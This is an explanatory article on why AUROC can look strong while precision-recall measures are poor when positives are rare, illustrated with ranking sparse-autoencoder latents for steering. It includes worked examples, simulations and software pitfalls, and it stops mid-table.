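# AUROC and precision-recall measures when positives are rare in interpretability evaluations

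## Ranking latents and scoring the ranking

AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a score ranks items that have some property (positives) above items that lack it (negatives). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many negatives are mixed in with the positives as one reads down the list from the top. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, researchers use these measures to check whether an easily computed score can pick out the few internal components that deserve more intensive testing. When those components are rare, the same ranking can look good by AUROC and poor by AUPRC.

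### Latents, and why researchers rank them

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single entries in that list seldom have one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few directions from a large learned stock. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoder computes

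h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero.

Each entry of h is a latent. A latent has an activation on each token, usually zero, and a decoder direction, the column of W_D that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Many papers call latents "features", and OpenAI uses both words in its work on a misaligned persona latent in GPT-4o. The full dictionary is the set of all latents in one SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and also evaluated existing ones with up to a million.

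One reason to search a dictionary is to find latents for steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs, to try to change what it writes. Testing whether a latent steers well is slow. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered each latent they tested at eight strengths, generated answers to 100 prompts at each strength, and recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. This takes 800 steered completions per latent, and would take 13.1 million for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. For dictionaries of that size, they labelled 75 to 100 latents in each experiment.

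Scoring a latent takes far less computation than testing it by steering. One score, neighbour density, is the mean cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours among the other decoder directions. It needs only the SAE's weights, so the model doesn't have to be run. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use a score that takes a single model run. They project the latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens the latent seems to promote. Then they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how much the highest-ranked of those tokens gains in rank and probability. Their steering test takes 50 generated texts per latent. When they dropped latents with a score below 0.01, about 60% of the sample, the average number of on-concept tokens per text rose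 by around 0.4 from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6.

The usual procedure is to score every latent and then test a shortlist. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a search of this kind at OpenAI, which began by selecting the latents whose activations differed most between a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning.

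A shortlist of latents is only as good as the score used to rank them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out that practitioners mostly rank latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour (correlations, differences in class means, a statistical test per latent), then use the top latents for interventions, even though varying with a behaviour is different from affecting it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and a feature-importance method selects 39 latents. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changes the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raises it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it shows only that this can happen, but their aggregate result points the same way. On held-out prompts, latents chosen by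 a gradient-based estimate of the intervention's effect had larger effects, on average, than latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. How well a quick score finds the right latents therefore needs to be measured against labels from the slower intervention test.

### What an item is

An AUROC in an interpretability paper may evaluate a ranking of latents, circuit edges or inputs. The formula is the same in all three cases, but prevalence, the share of items that are positive, refers to different items in each.

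When the items are latents, the positives are the latents that have the property. Khan and colleagues called a latent steerable if a strength of 3 or less was enough, and decoder geometry separated steerable latents from the rest with an AUROC between 0.610 and 0.822, depending on the model, the SAE and the layer. In the experiment that gave 0.610, prevalence (the share of latents that are steerable) was high, at 62 of the 88 latents in the calculation, or 70%. Those 88 had passed two rounds of selection for relevance to refusal, and the experiment did not measure prevalence in the rest of the 16,384-latent dictionary.

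Scoring a ranking of circuit edges requires a different kind of label, namely whether each edge belongs to the circuit. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and other submodules and whose edges are the routes by which information passes between them. A circuit-finding method scores the edges. Labeling them requires a network whose circuit is known, so Mueller and colleagues trained one to implement a circuit they had chosen beforehand, and reported AUROC over its edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had already plotted ROC curves for edges, and also for nodes, because some of the methods it compared work only on nodes.

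Here, prevalence is the circuit's share of the edges, which depends on the task and the size of the network. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested a graph neural network on 16 cases with 110 to 1,520 edges each. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the edges, and the median AUROC was 0.946.

When the items are inputs, the researcher fixes one latent and tests whether it fires on a concept. Each item is a text, the label records whether the text expresses the concept, and the score is usually the latent's highest activation in the text. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such texts for 500 concepts at each of four sites in two models. The basic set is half positive and half negative, and they added hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense the latent should ignore. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses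 ten of these concepts, with 36 positives, 36 random negatives and two to eight hard negatives for each, which puts prevalence at about 47%. The test set's designers chose that prevalence, and most concepts are surely much rarer in ordinary text. Some evaluations of this type use a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation exceeds zero, and reports precision and recall at that threshold.

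Researchers can also rank latents by their AUROC over inputs. *VFUSE* (2026), a search for signs of virulence inside protein-structure models, computes this AUROC for each of 12,288 latents and uses it to pick out those associated with virulence. In a robustness check, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks a whole dictionary the same way and keeps the top 100 latents that pass its statistical filters. A latent with an AUROC of 0.9 in such a study separates two sets of inputs well. Measuring how many of the top 100 latents have the property the researchers are looking for requires labels for the latents themselves, and the relevant prevalence is the share of all latents that have it.

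### From a ranked list to two curves

Choose a threshold and treat every item that scores above it as a find. Comparing the finds with the labels gives four counts, the confusion table:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Below the threshold | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, define the three rates that matter from these counts, and prevalence follows from the same table:

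- recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives above the threshold;
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negatives above the threshold;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of items above the threshold that are positive;
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

The refusal detector in *Look Before You Steer* is a keyword matcher, which Khan and colleagues checked against an independent judge on 160 completions, half of them refusals. The matcher flagged 46 of the 80 refusals and one of the 80 other completions. Recall is 46/80, or 57.5%, the FPR is 1/80, or 1.25%, and precision is 46/47, or 97.9%. Recall uses only the refusals, in the left column of the table, and the FPR uses only the non-refusals, in the right column. If the sample held ten times as many non-refusals of the same sort, neither would change, but precision would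 fall because it uses both columns.

A single threshold gives a single table. To grade the whole ranking, one moves the threshold down the list an item at a time. Suppose ten items, two of them positive, with the positives in second and fifth place:

| Rank | Label | TP | FP | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | positive | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
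| 3 | negative | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | negative | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 5 | positive | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 6 | negative | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 7 | negative | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| 8 | negative | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | negative | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 10 | negative | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The ROC curve plots recall (vertical) against FPR (horizontal). It starts at the origin and moves right by 1/8 for each negative and up by 1/2 for each positive. In this ranking, it goes one step right, up to 0.5, two steps right, up to 1, and five steps right to the corner. The area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 1 = 0.75.

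Counting pairs gives the same number without a drawing. Two positives and eight negatives make 16 positive-negative pairs. The positive in second place outranks seven negatives and the one in fifth place outranks five, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and 12/16 = 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair, which matters for latents because many of their activations are exactly zero. Statisticians call this count the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, as Davis and Goadrich note. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores 0.5 on average at any prevalence.

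The precision-recall curve plots precision (vertical) against recall (horizontal), using the same table. It has a sawtooth shape because precision rises at each positive and falls in between. Precision rises to 0.50 at the first positive, falls to 0.25 while recall stays at 0.5, and rises to 0.40 at the second positive. It then falls to 0.20, the prevalence, because every item is above the threshold by the end. The most common estimate of the area under the curve is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive. For this list it is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. Other estimators can give different values. The precision column also contains precision at k, the share of positives among the k top-ranked items, which is 0.50 at k = 2 and 0.40 at k = 5.

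Davis and Goadrich prove that, for a fixed set of items, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve, except where recall is zero. The curves therefore contain the same information, but their areas summarize it differently. If the two positives move to first and sixth place, they outrank eight and four negatives, which again gives 12 pairs and an AUROC of 0.75. Average precision, however, rises from 0.45 to (1 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.67, because one positive is now ranked first.

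### A dictionary with 82 positives

Ten items are too few to show the effect of rare positives, so the next example uses a hypothetical dictionary of 16,384 latents, the size of several in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In this example, 82 of the latents, or 0.5%, are positive, meaning that steering with any one of them produces the behaviour a researcher wants. Steering with any of the other 16,302 does not. The figure of 82 does not come from an experiment, and the true share for a given behaviour could be higher or lower.

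Suppose also that the researcher can test only 100 latents, which takes 80,000 completions at 800 per latent. A random 100 would contain half a positive on average, while a perfect score would rank all 82 positives in the top 100. Any real score falls somewhere between, and AUROC evaluates it by counting how many of the 82 × 16,302 (about 1.34 million) positive-negative pairs it orders correctly. On this dictionary's ROC curve, each positive adds 1.2 percentage points of recall, while each percentage point of FPR corresponds to 163 negatives, about twice the total number of positives.

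## Why a high AUROC can go with mostly false finds

Suppose a researcher ranks this dictionary with a good score, one with an AUROC of 0.95. A random positive then outscores a random negative 19 times out of 20. In a simple model of such a score, the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives' scores follow a normal distribution of the same width with mean d. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

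AUROC = P(difference > 0) = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33.

If the threshold is set at the positives' mean, half the positives score above it, so recall is 0.5. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, and 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the FPR is 0.01. In the dictionary, this gives 41 true finds (half of 82) and 163 false ones (1% of 16,302). Four out of five finds are false, even though the AUROC is 0.95.

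### AUROC does not depend on prevalence

The AUROC calculation above did not use the number of positives or negatives. Adding more negatives of the same kind changes neither recall nor the FPR, so the ROC curve stays the same. Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion. In the ten-item list of the previous section, 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs were in the right order. Replacing each of the eight negatives with ten copies gives 160 pairs, 120 of them in the right order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the threshold that captures both positives now lets through 30 negatives instead of three, and precision falls from 0.40 to 0.06.

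Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this invariance by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew sets of 10,000 scores from pairs of normal distributions like the ones above, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50% of each set, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. For each of three classifiers, from weak to strong, the median AUROC was the same at all three prevalences.

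AUROC is unaffected by the number of negatives only if the mix of negatives stays the same. Richardson and colleagues also added negatives in two ways to the test set of a real model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding randomly sampled negatives left AUROC unchanged. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised AUROC, because almost every positive outranks them, but didn't change AUPRC.

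The same can happen with a dictionary. If it gains another 16,302 latents that all score below every positive, the total number of pairs doubles but the number of misordered pairs stays the same. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.95 to 0.975, but a researcher who tests the top 100 latents would still test the same 100.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Precision does change with prevalence, and a short derivation gives the amount. Let N be the number of items and p the prevalence. There are pN positives, and a share TPR of them score above the threshold, so TP = pN·TPR. There are (1 − p)N negatives, so FP = (1 − p)N·FPR. Substituting these into TP / (TP + FP), N cancels and

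precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses the ratio of positives to negatives instead of p and studies how precision changes with that ratio at fixed recall. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that if TPR and FPR are both fixed, precision tends to zero as positives become rarer.

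The table applies the formula to the 0.95 score at recall 0.5 and FPR 0.01, for dictionaries of 16,384 latents that differ only in prevalence:

| Prevalence | Positives | True finds | False finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,192 | 4,096 | 82 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1,638 | 819 | 147 | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | 82 | 41 | 163 | 0.20 |
| 0.05% | 8 | 4 | 164 | 0.02 |

The number of false finds only doubles from the top row to the bottom one. Precision collapses mainly because the true finds disappear.

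The formula is easier to use in your head when written as a ratio:

true finds / false finds = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

At this threshold TPR/FPR is 50, meaning a positive is 50 times as likely as a negative to score above it. But the dictionary has 199 negatives for every positive, so the finds contain about four negatives for every positive. True finds would outnumber false ones only if TPR/FPR were above 199.

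Similar AUROCs can therefore correspond to quite different precisions for different kinds of item. In the circuit-finding tests by Tan and colleagues, the median prevalence was 5.7% and the median AUROC was 0.946. If the edge scores had the normal shape assumed here, recovering half of a circuit's edges at those medians would give a precision a little above 70%. For the latents in the dictionary, an AUROC of 0.95 gives a precision of 20%.

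Precision can still reach 100% when positives are rare. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1.0 at any prevalence, but a given FPR lowers average precision far more when positives are rare. In the dictionary, reaching 50% precision at recall 0.5 would mean cutting the FPR from 0.01 to 0.0025, which would leave 41 false finds. Reaching 90% would mean an FPR of about 0.0003, or five false finds. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUROC would be 0.976 in the first case and 0.993 in the second. Precision thus rises from 20% to 90% while the AUROC rises by only 0.043.

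This is why AUROCs bunch near 1. In the simulations of *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the AUROC of forecasts with strongly separated scores stayed between 0.996 and 1.000 as prevalence varied over five orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that AUROC is uninformative for telling models apart when events are very rare.

### The left end of the ROC curve

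A researcher who can test only 100 latents will stop before reaching the threshold used above, which 204 latents pass. With the 0.95 score, the top 100 contain on average about 31 positives and 69 negatives. That is much better than a random 100, but most of the finds are still false. Those 69 negatives are 0.4% of all the negatives in the dictionary, so only the part of the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and about 0.004 matters to this researcher.

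That part contributes almost nothing to the area. Even the wider strip of false positive rates from 0 to 0.01 could add at most 0.01 to the AUROC, since recall cannot exceed 1, and with the normal scores assumed here it adds about 0.004. The remaining 0.946 comes from thresholds that would put more than 200 latents on the shortlist.

Large improvements at the top of the list can therefore leave the AUROC almost unchanged. Suppose someone improves the score so that the 41 highest-scoring positives rank above every negative, and the order is otherwise the same. The number of positives in the top 41 places rises from about 20 to 41, but the AUROC rises only from 0.950 to 0.951. The change is small because only about 1,700 of the roughly 67,000 misordered pairs in the original ranking involved these 41 positives. The rest involved lower-scoring positives, each of which has hundreds or thousands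 of negatives above it.

AUROC gives every pair the same weight. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the list. In the dictionary, swapping places 9,000 and 9,001 counts as much as swapping places 1 and 2, although a researcher who can run only 100 tests will never look at place 9,000.

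### An AUROC of 0.75 with a better shortlist

A ranking with a much lower AUROC can even have a better shortlist. Suppose there are two ways for a latent to produce the behaviour, and a score detects only one of them. It puts 41 of the 82 positives at the very top of the list and scatters the other 41 at random among the negatives. The top 41 outrank every negative, and the others outrank half of the negatives on average, so

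AUROC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The table gives the average number of positives that a researcher would find by testing from the top of each list:

| Latents tested | Positives found, AUROC 0.95 | Positives found, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 41 |
| 100 | 31 | 41 |
| 204 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 43 |
| 4,000 | 78 | 51 |

The 0.75 ranking is better for up to about 200 tests. Its first 41 finds are all correct, and at 100 tests it is still ten positives ahead. Beyond about 200 tests, the 0.95 ranking leads. A researcher who wanted nearly all the positives could find 78 of them in about 4,000 tests with the 0.95 ranking, but would need more than 14,000 with the 0.75 ranking. The higher AUROC comes from this advantage further down the list, which a researcher who can run only a small number of tests doesn't reach.

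This reversal is possible because the two ROC curves cross. The 0.75 ranking's curve rises vertically to a recall of 0.5, then runs straight to the top right corner. The 0.95 ranking's curve starts below it and crosses above it at an FPR of about 0.01.

### Simulations with equal AUROCs

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a milder version of the same contrast. In their "good early retrieval" case, the positives' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the negatives' scores bunch near 0. In their "poor early retrieval" case, the negatives' scores are spread evenly and the positives' scores bunch near 1. The AUROC is 0.8 in both cases. They drew 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times.

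With poor early retrieval, the threshold that captures 500 positives also lets through 160 of the 1,000 negatives in the balanced sample, or 1,600 of the 10,000 in the imbalanced one. Both results lie at the same point on the ROC curve, but precision falls from about 75% to about 25%, only because positives are rarer. Precision also depends on the shape of the curve, even when AUROC and prevalence stay the same. The distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier used imply that, with 10,000 negatives, the threshold that captures the top 100 positives lets through about one negative under good early retrieval (99% precision) and about 260 under poor early retrieval (28% precision).

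Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots mislead readers through "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". The poor-retrieval example has a specificity (1 − FPR) of 84%, which sounds fairly reliable, but with ten negatives for every positive, three-quarters of the finds were false. They recommend precision-recall plots because precision is the share of finds that are correct. In their survey of 33 genome-wide studies that used one popular type of classifier on large imbalanced datasets, 22 reported ROC curves or AUROC and four reported precision-recall curves or AUPRC.

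They also re-evaluated five programs for finding microRNA genes, which code for short RNAs that regulate other genes. One test set came from the genome of the worm *C. elegans* and contained 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC of 0.772 and a higher AUPRC of 0.106. It could find about a quarter of the genes at a precision of about 25%, or roughly 28 genes along with 83 false finds. The other four programs, including RNAmicro, had very low precision at every level of recall, so a biologist who chose by AUROC would have had a worse shortlist.

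The same study also tested MiRFinder on an easier set of 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 negatives that were shuffled versions of real sequences. On this set it had an AUROC of 0.992 and an AUPRC of 0.945. Lower prevalence explains only part of the fall in AUPRC on the worm genome, because prevalence cannot have lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.772. The worm negatives were probably also harder to reject, since another program had already picked them out as likely functional RNAs.

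Drug discovery has a search problem much like the one with latents. In virtual screening, a model ranks chemical compounds by how likely they are to be active against a target, and chemists test the top of the list. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, adapted Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations to this setting, with 100 active compounds and 10,000 inactive ones. The inactive compounds' scores always followed a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. The active compounds' scores followed either a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and the same standard deviation, or a beta distribution that places many of them near 1, well above the inactive compounds, and leaves a minority low in the list.

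Over ten runs of each simulation, the average AUROC was almost the same for both, while AUPRC and the enrichment factor were markedly higher with the beta distribution. The enrichment factor measures how many of the active compounds are in the top few percent of the list. The stated distributions imply roughly these values:

| Scores of active compounds | AUROC | AUPRC | Active compounds in the top 1% |
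|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.921 | 0.27 | 32 of 101 |
| Beta | 0.924 | 0.73 | 70 of 101 |

A chemist who tested the top 1% would find more than twice as many active compounds with the beta scores, even though the AUROCs differ by only 0.003. Robinson and colleagues note that the early part of the ROC curve also shows this advantage, but that published benchmarks often include only the area.

These simulations establish that AUROC can miss large differences at the top of a list. They are weak evidence of how often it does so in practice, because their designers chose the distributions to make the effect visible. Robinson and colleagues also plotted AUROC and AUPRC for a neural network on 1,310 real drug assays and found that the two were not necessarily well correlated, with AUPRC varying much more. But prevalence differed greatly between assays, and in 165 of them at least one test set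 was 90% active or more. Those differences in prevalence, rather than differences in how well the network ordered the top of each list, could explain much of the spread in AUPRC.

### In what sense AUROC is misleading

Rare positives do not inflate AUROC. In the running example, 0.95 is the correct chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, whether positives make up 50% of the dictionary or 0.05%. Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" of performance when one class is much larger than the other, and papers still make this claim about AUROC. One is *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026), which explains that the FPR divides false positives by a very large number of negatives. That arithmetic is right, but it does not make the AUROC too high.

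Richardson and colleagues make this objection to Saito and Rehmsmeier directly. In one of their own simulations, the same point on the ROC curve gives a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They reject some readers' conclusion that the curve hides poor performance in the second case, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate both precisions from the curve. The two research groups agree on the numbers but disagree about whether a measure is at fault when people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

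AUROC measures how often a random positive outscores a random negative. A researcher with 100 tests wants to know how many of the top 100 latents are positive, which can't be calculated from AUROC alone. The calculation also requires the prevalence and the shape of the left end of the ROC curve. McDermott and colleagues accept that a misleadingly high AUROC can be a real problem for communicating results, but they consider this a separate matter from which measure should decide between two models.

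Richardson and colleagues propose a partial AUROC for people who care mainly about the top of the list. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, rescaled so that a random ranking still scores 0.5. With an FPR limit of 0.1, it separates good from poor early retrieval in simulations modelled on Saito and Rehmsmeier's, and it still does not depend on prevalence.

A limit of 0.1, however, is far too loose for the searches in this example. Richardson and colleagues suggest it for a scientist who can test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, where it would cover close to 10,000 negatives. In the dictionary, it would cover 1,630 negatives, and the 0.95 ranking would still score higher than the 0.75 ranking, even though the latter finds ten more positives in 100 tests. A limit of about 0.004, which matches the budget of 100 tests, puts the 0.75 ranking ahead.

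## How AUPRC is computed and how it moves with prevalence

AUPRC is also higher for the 0.75 ranking, even without a limit on the FPR. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it is about 0.51 for the 0.75 ranking and 0.30 for the 0.95 ranking. Neither value means much alone, because AUPRC changes with prevalence and different programs can compute different areas from the same scores.

### Average precision

Average precision goes through the distinct scores from highest to lowest and uses each one as a threshold:

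AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold and R₀ = 0. This is the formula behind scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library. A threshold that adds only negatives leaves recall unchanged and contributes nothing. If no two items share a score, each of the m positives raises recall by 1/m, so the formula reduces to the simple mean used for the ten-item list.

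In the 0.75 ranking, precision is 1 at each of the top 41 positives, which together contribute 0.5 to the total. The other 41 positives follow at intervals of roughly 390 negatives. Precision is about 0.10 at the first of these and 0.005 at the last, and together they add less than 0.01. In the 0.95 ranking, precision falls smoothly from 0.88 at a recall of 0.05 to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. The average precision over all levels of recall is 0.30.

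### Why straight lines give the wrong area

It is tempting to plot a few precision-recall points, join them with straight lines and measure the area underneath. This works for ROC curves but not for precision-recall curves. Davis and Goadrich explain why with a set of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. Point A has 5 true and 5 false positives, and point B has 10 true and 30 false positives. Between them, the list gains 25 negatives for 5 positives, or five negatives per positive. If they arrive at a steady rate, the counts and the precision are:

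| TP | FP | Recall | Correct precision | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 (B) | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

TP and FP both grow linearly, but precision is TP divided by their sum, so it drops quickly at first and then levels off. In general, after x more positives,

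precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s·x), with s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A).

The error from linear interpolation grows with the distance between the points and with s, which tends to be large when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich's extreme example has 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and a single measured point, at recall 0.02 and precision 1. Correct interpolation gives an area of 0.031, while linear interpolation gives 0.50.

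scikit-learn dropped linear interpolation from its average precision in version 0.19, and its documentation warns that the straight-line area "can be too optimistic". The error can also go the other way in a very small set. For the ten-item list with positives in second and fifth place, average precision is 0.45, but straight lines give 0.29, because each line starts from the low precision just before a positive. With many distinct scores the choice hardly matters. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, computed both areas for 100 positives and 9,900 negatives and got 0.354 and 0.353.

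### Tied scores

Points are far apart mainly when many items have the same score, as SAE latents often do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes an SAE in which 32 of 4,096 latents are active on each token. If the score is a latent's activation on one token, more than 99% of the latents tie at zero. Using many tokens breaks most of these ties, but not those among dead latents, which *SynthSAEBench* defines as latents that never fire in the evaluation set. Scores derived from activations can have the same problem. Guo and colleagues note that a linear probe that reads only the final token predicts no effect from switching off a latent that never fires on that token. Scores that use only decoder directions, such as neighbour density, rarely tie.

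Tied items pass a threshold together, so a block of ties adds one point to the curve, however large it is. Suppose a score in the 16,384-latent dictionary is 1 for the 164 latents that fire on some prompt and 0 for the rest, and that 41 of the 82 positives are among the 164. The curve then has two points, one at recall 0.5 and precision 0.25 and one at recall 1 and precision 0.005. The reported AUPRC depends on what the software does next:

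| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.13 |
| Correct interpolation | 0.13 |
| Straight lines, with the curve starting at precision 1 | 0.38 |
| Ties left in file order, with positives listed first | 0.67 |

Anyone who sorts latents with their own code risks the result in the last row, because a stable sort leaves tied items in their original order. The ordering in that row also raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.996. Precision at k also depends on how ties are ordered. All 164 latents tie for first place here, so precision at 100 could be anything from 0 to 0.41, and the sensible figure to report is the average over orders, 0.25.

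If every latent has the same score, the average-precision formula returns the prevalence. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same convention. Computing the area with straight lines that start at precision 1 would give this uninformative score an AUPRC of 0.50.

Published software differs in how it computes AUPRC. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same predictions of which blood cells were CD4⁺ T cells. The predictions were yes-or-no labels, so there were only two distinct scores, and the tools returned six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values and linear interpolation the highest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one team's place among 13 ranged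 from first to last depending on the tool. Most of the tools gave identical AUROCs. Chen and colleagues advise against linear interpolation and ask papers to state the tool, its version and its method.

Ties also cause a problem for average precision, because it assigns every positive in a block of tied scores the precision at the end of that block. When Baygin and colleagues rounded their scores to seven distinct values, average precision fell from 0.354 to 0.230, while the area computed by linear interpolation rose to 0.412. It is therefore hard to use AUPRC to compare two scoring methods that produce different numbers of ties, even with the same software.

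### When the two areas must agree

If one ranking's curve dominates another's, meaning it is at least as high everywhere, that ranking has both the larger AUROC and the larger AUPRC. This follows from Davis and Goadrich's proof that, for a fixed set of items, one ranking's curve dominates another's in ROC space if and only if it dominates in precision-recall space. The proof compares the two rankings at equal recall, where they have the same number of true positives. The ranking with the lower FPR then has fewer false positives and so higher precision, and the same steps work in reverse. The result holds at any prevalence.

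The theorem doesn't apply when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The first ranking places more than half of the positives near the top.

The 0.75 and 0.95 rankings also cross, at a recall of 0.5 and an FPR of about 0.01. AUPRC averages over recall, so the stretch before the crossing makes up half of the horizontal axis. AUROC averages over the FPR, and the same stretch makes up 1% of that axis. (McDermott and colleagues' theorems describe this difference in weighting exactly.)

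### The chance level

When items are ranked at random, those above any threshold contain about the same share of positives as the whole set. Precision is therefore close to the prevalence at every level of recall, and so is AUPRC. An AUPRC of 0.05 is ten times the chance level when prevalence is 0.5% but equal to chance when prevalence is 5%, so readers need to know the prevalence to interpret it.

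The average over random orders is in fact slightly above the prevalence. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with one positive and one negative. The two possible orders have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, which gives a mean of 0.75 at a prevalence of 0.5. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the mean for the top k places of a list. For a whole list of N items with m positives, their formula becomes

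E[AP] = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)·H_N / [N(N − 1)],

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.577.

With 82 positives in 16,384 latents, the mean AUPRC over random orderings is 0.0056, compared with a prevalence of 0.0050. With eight positives, the mean is 0.0011, more than twice the prevalence. With one positive in 100 labelled latents, it is 0.052, five times the prevalence. An uninformative score can therefore appear to beat chance on a small set with very few positives. The AUPRC of a single random ordering can also be much further from the prevalence than the mean is.

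### AUPRCs at different prevalences

The table gives approximate AUPRCs for the two rankings at different prevalences, with their ROC curves unchanged:

| Prevalence | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
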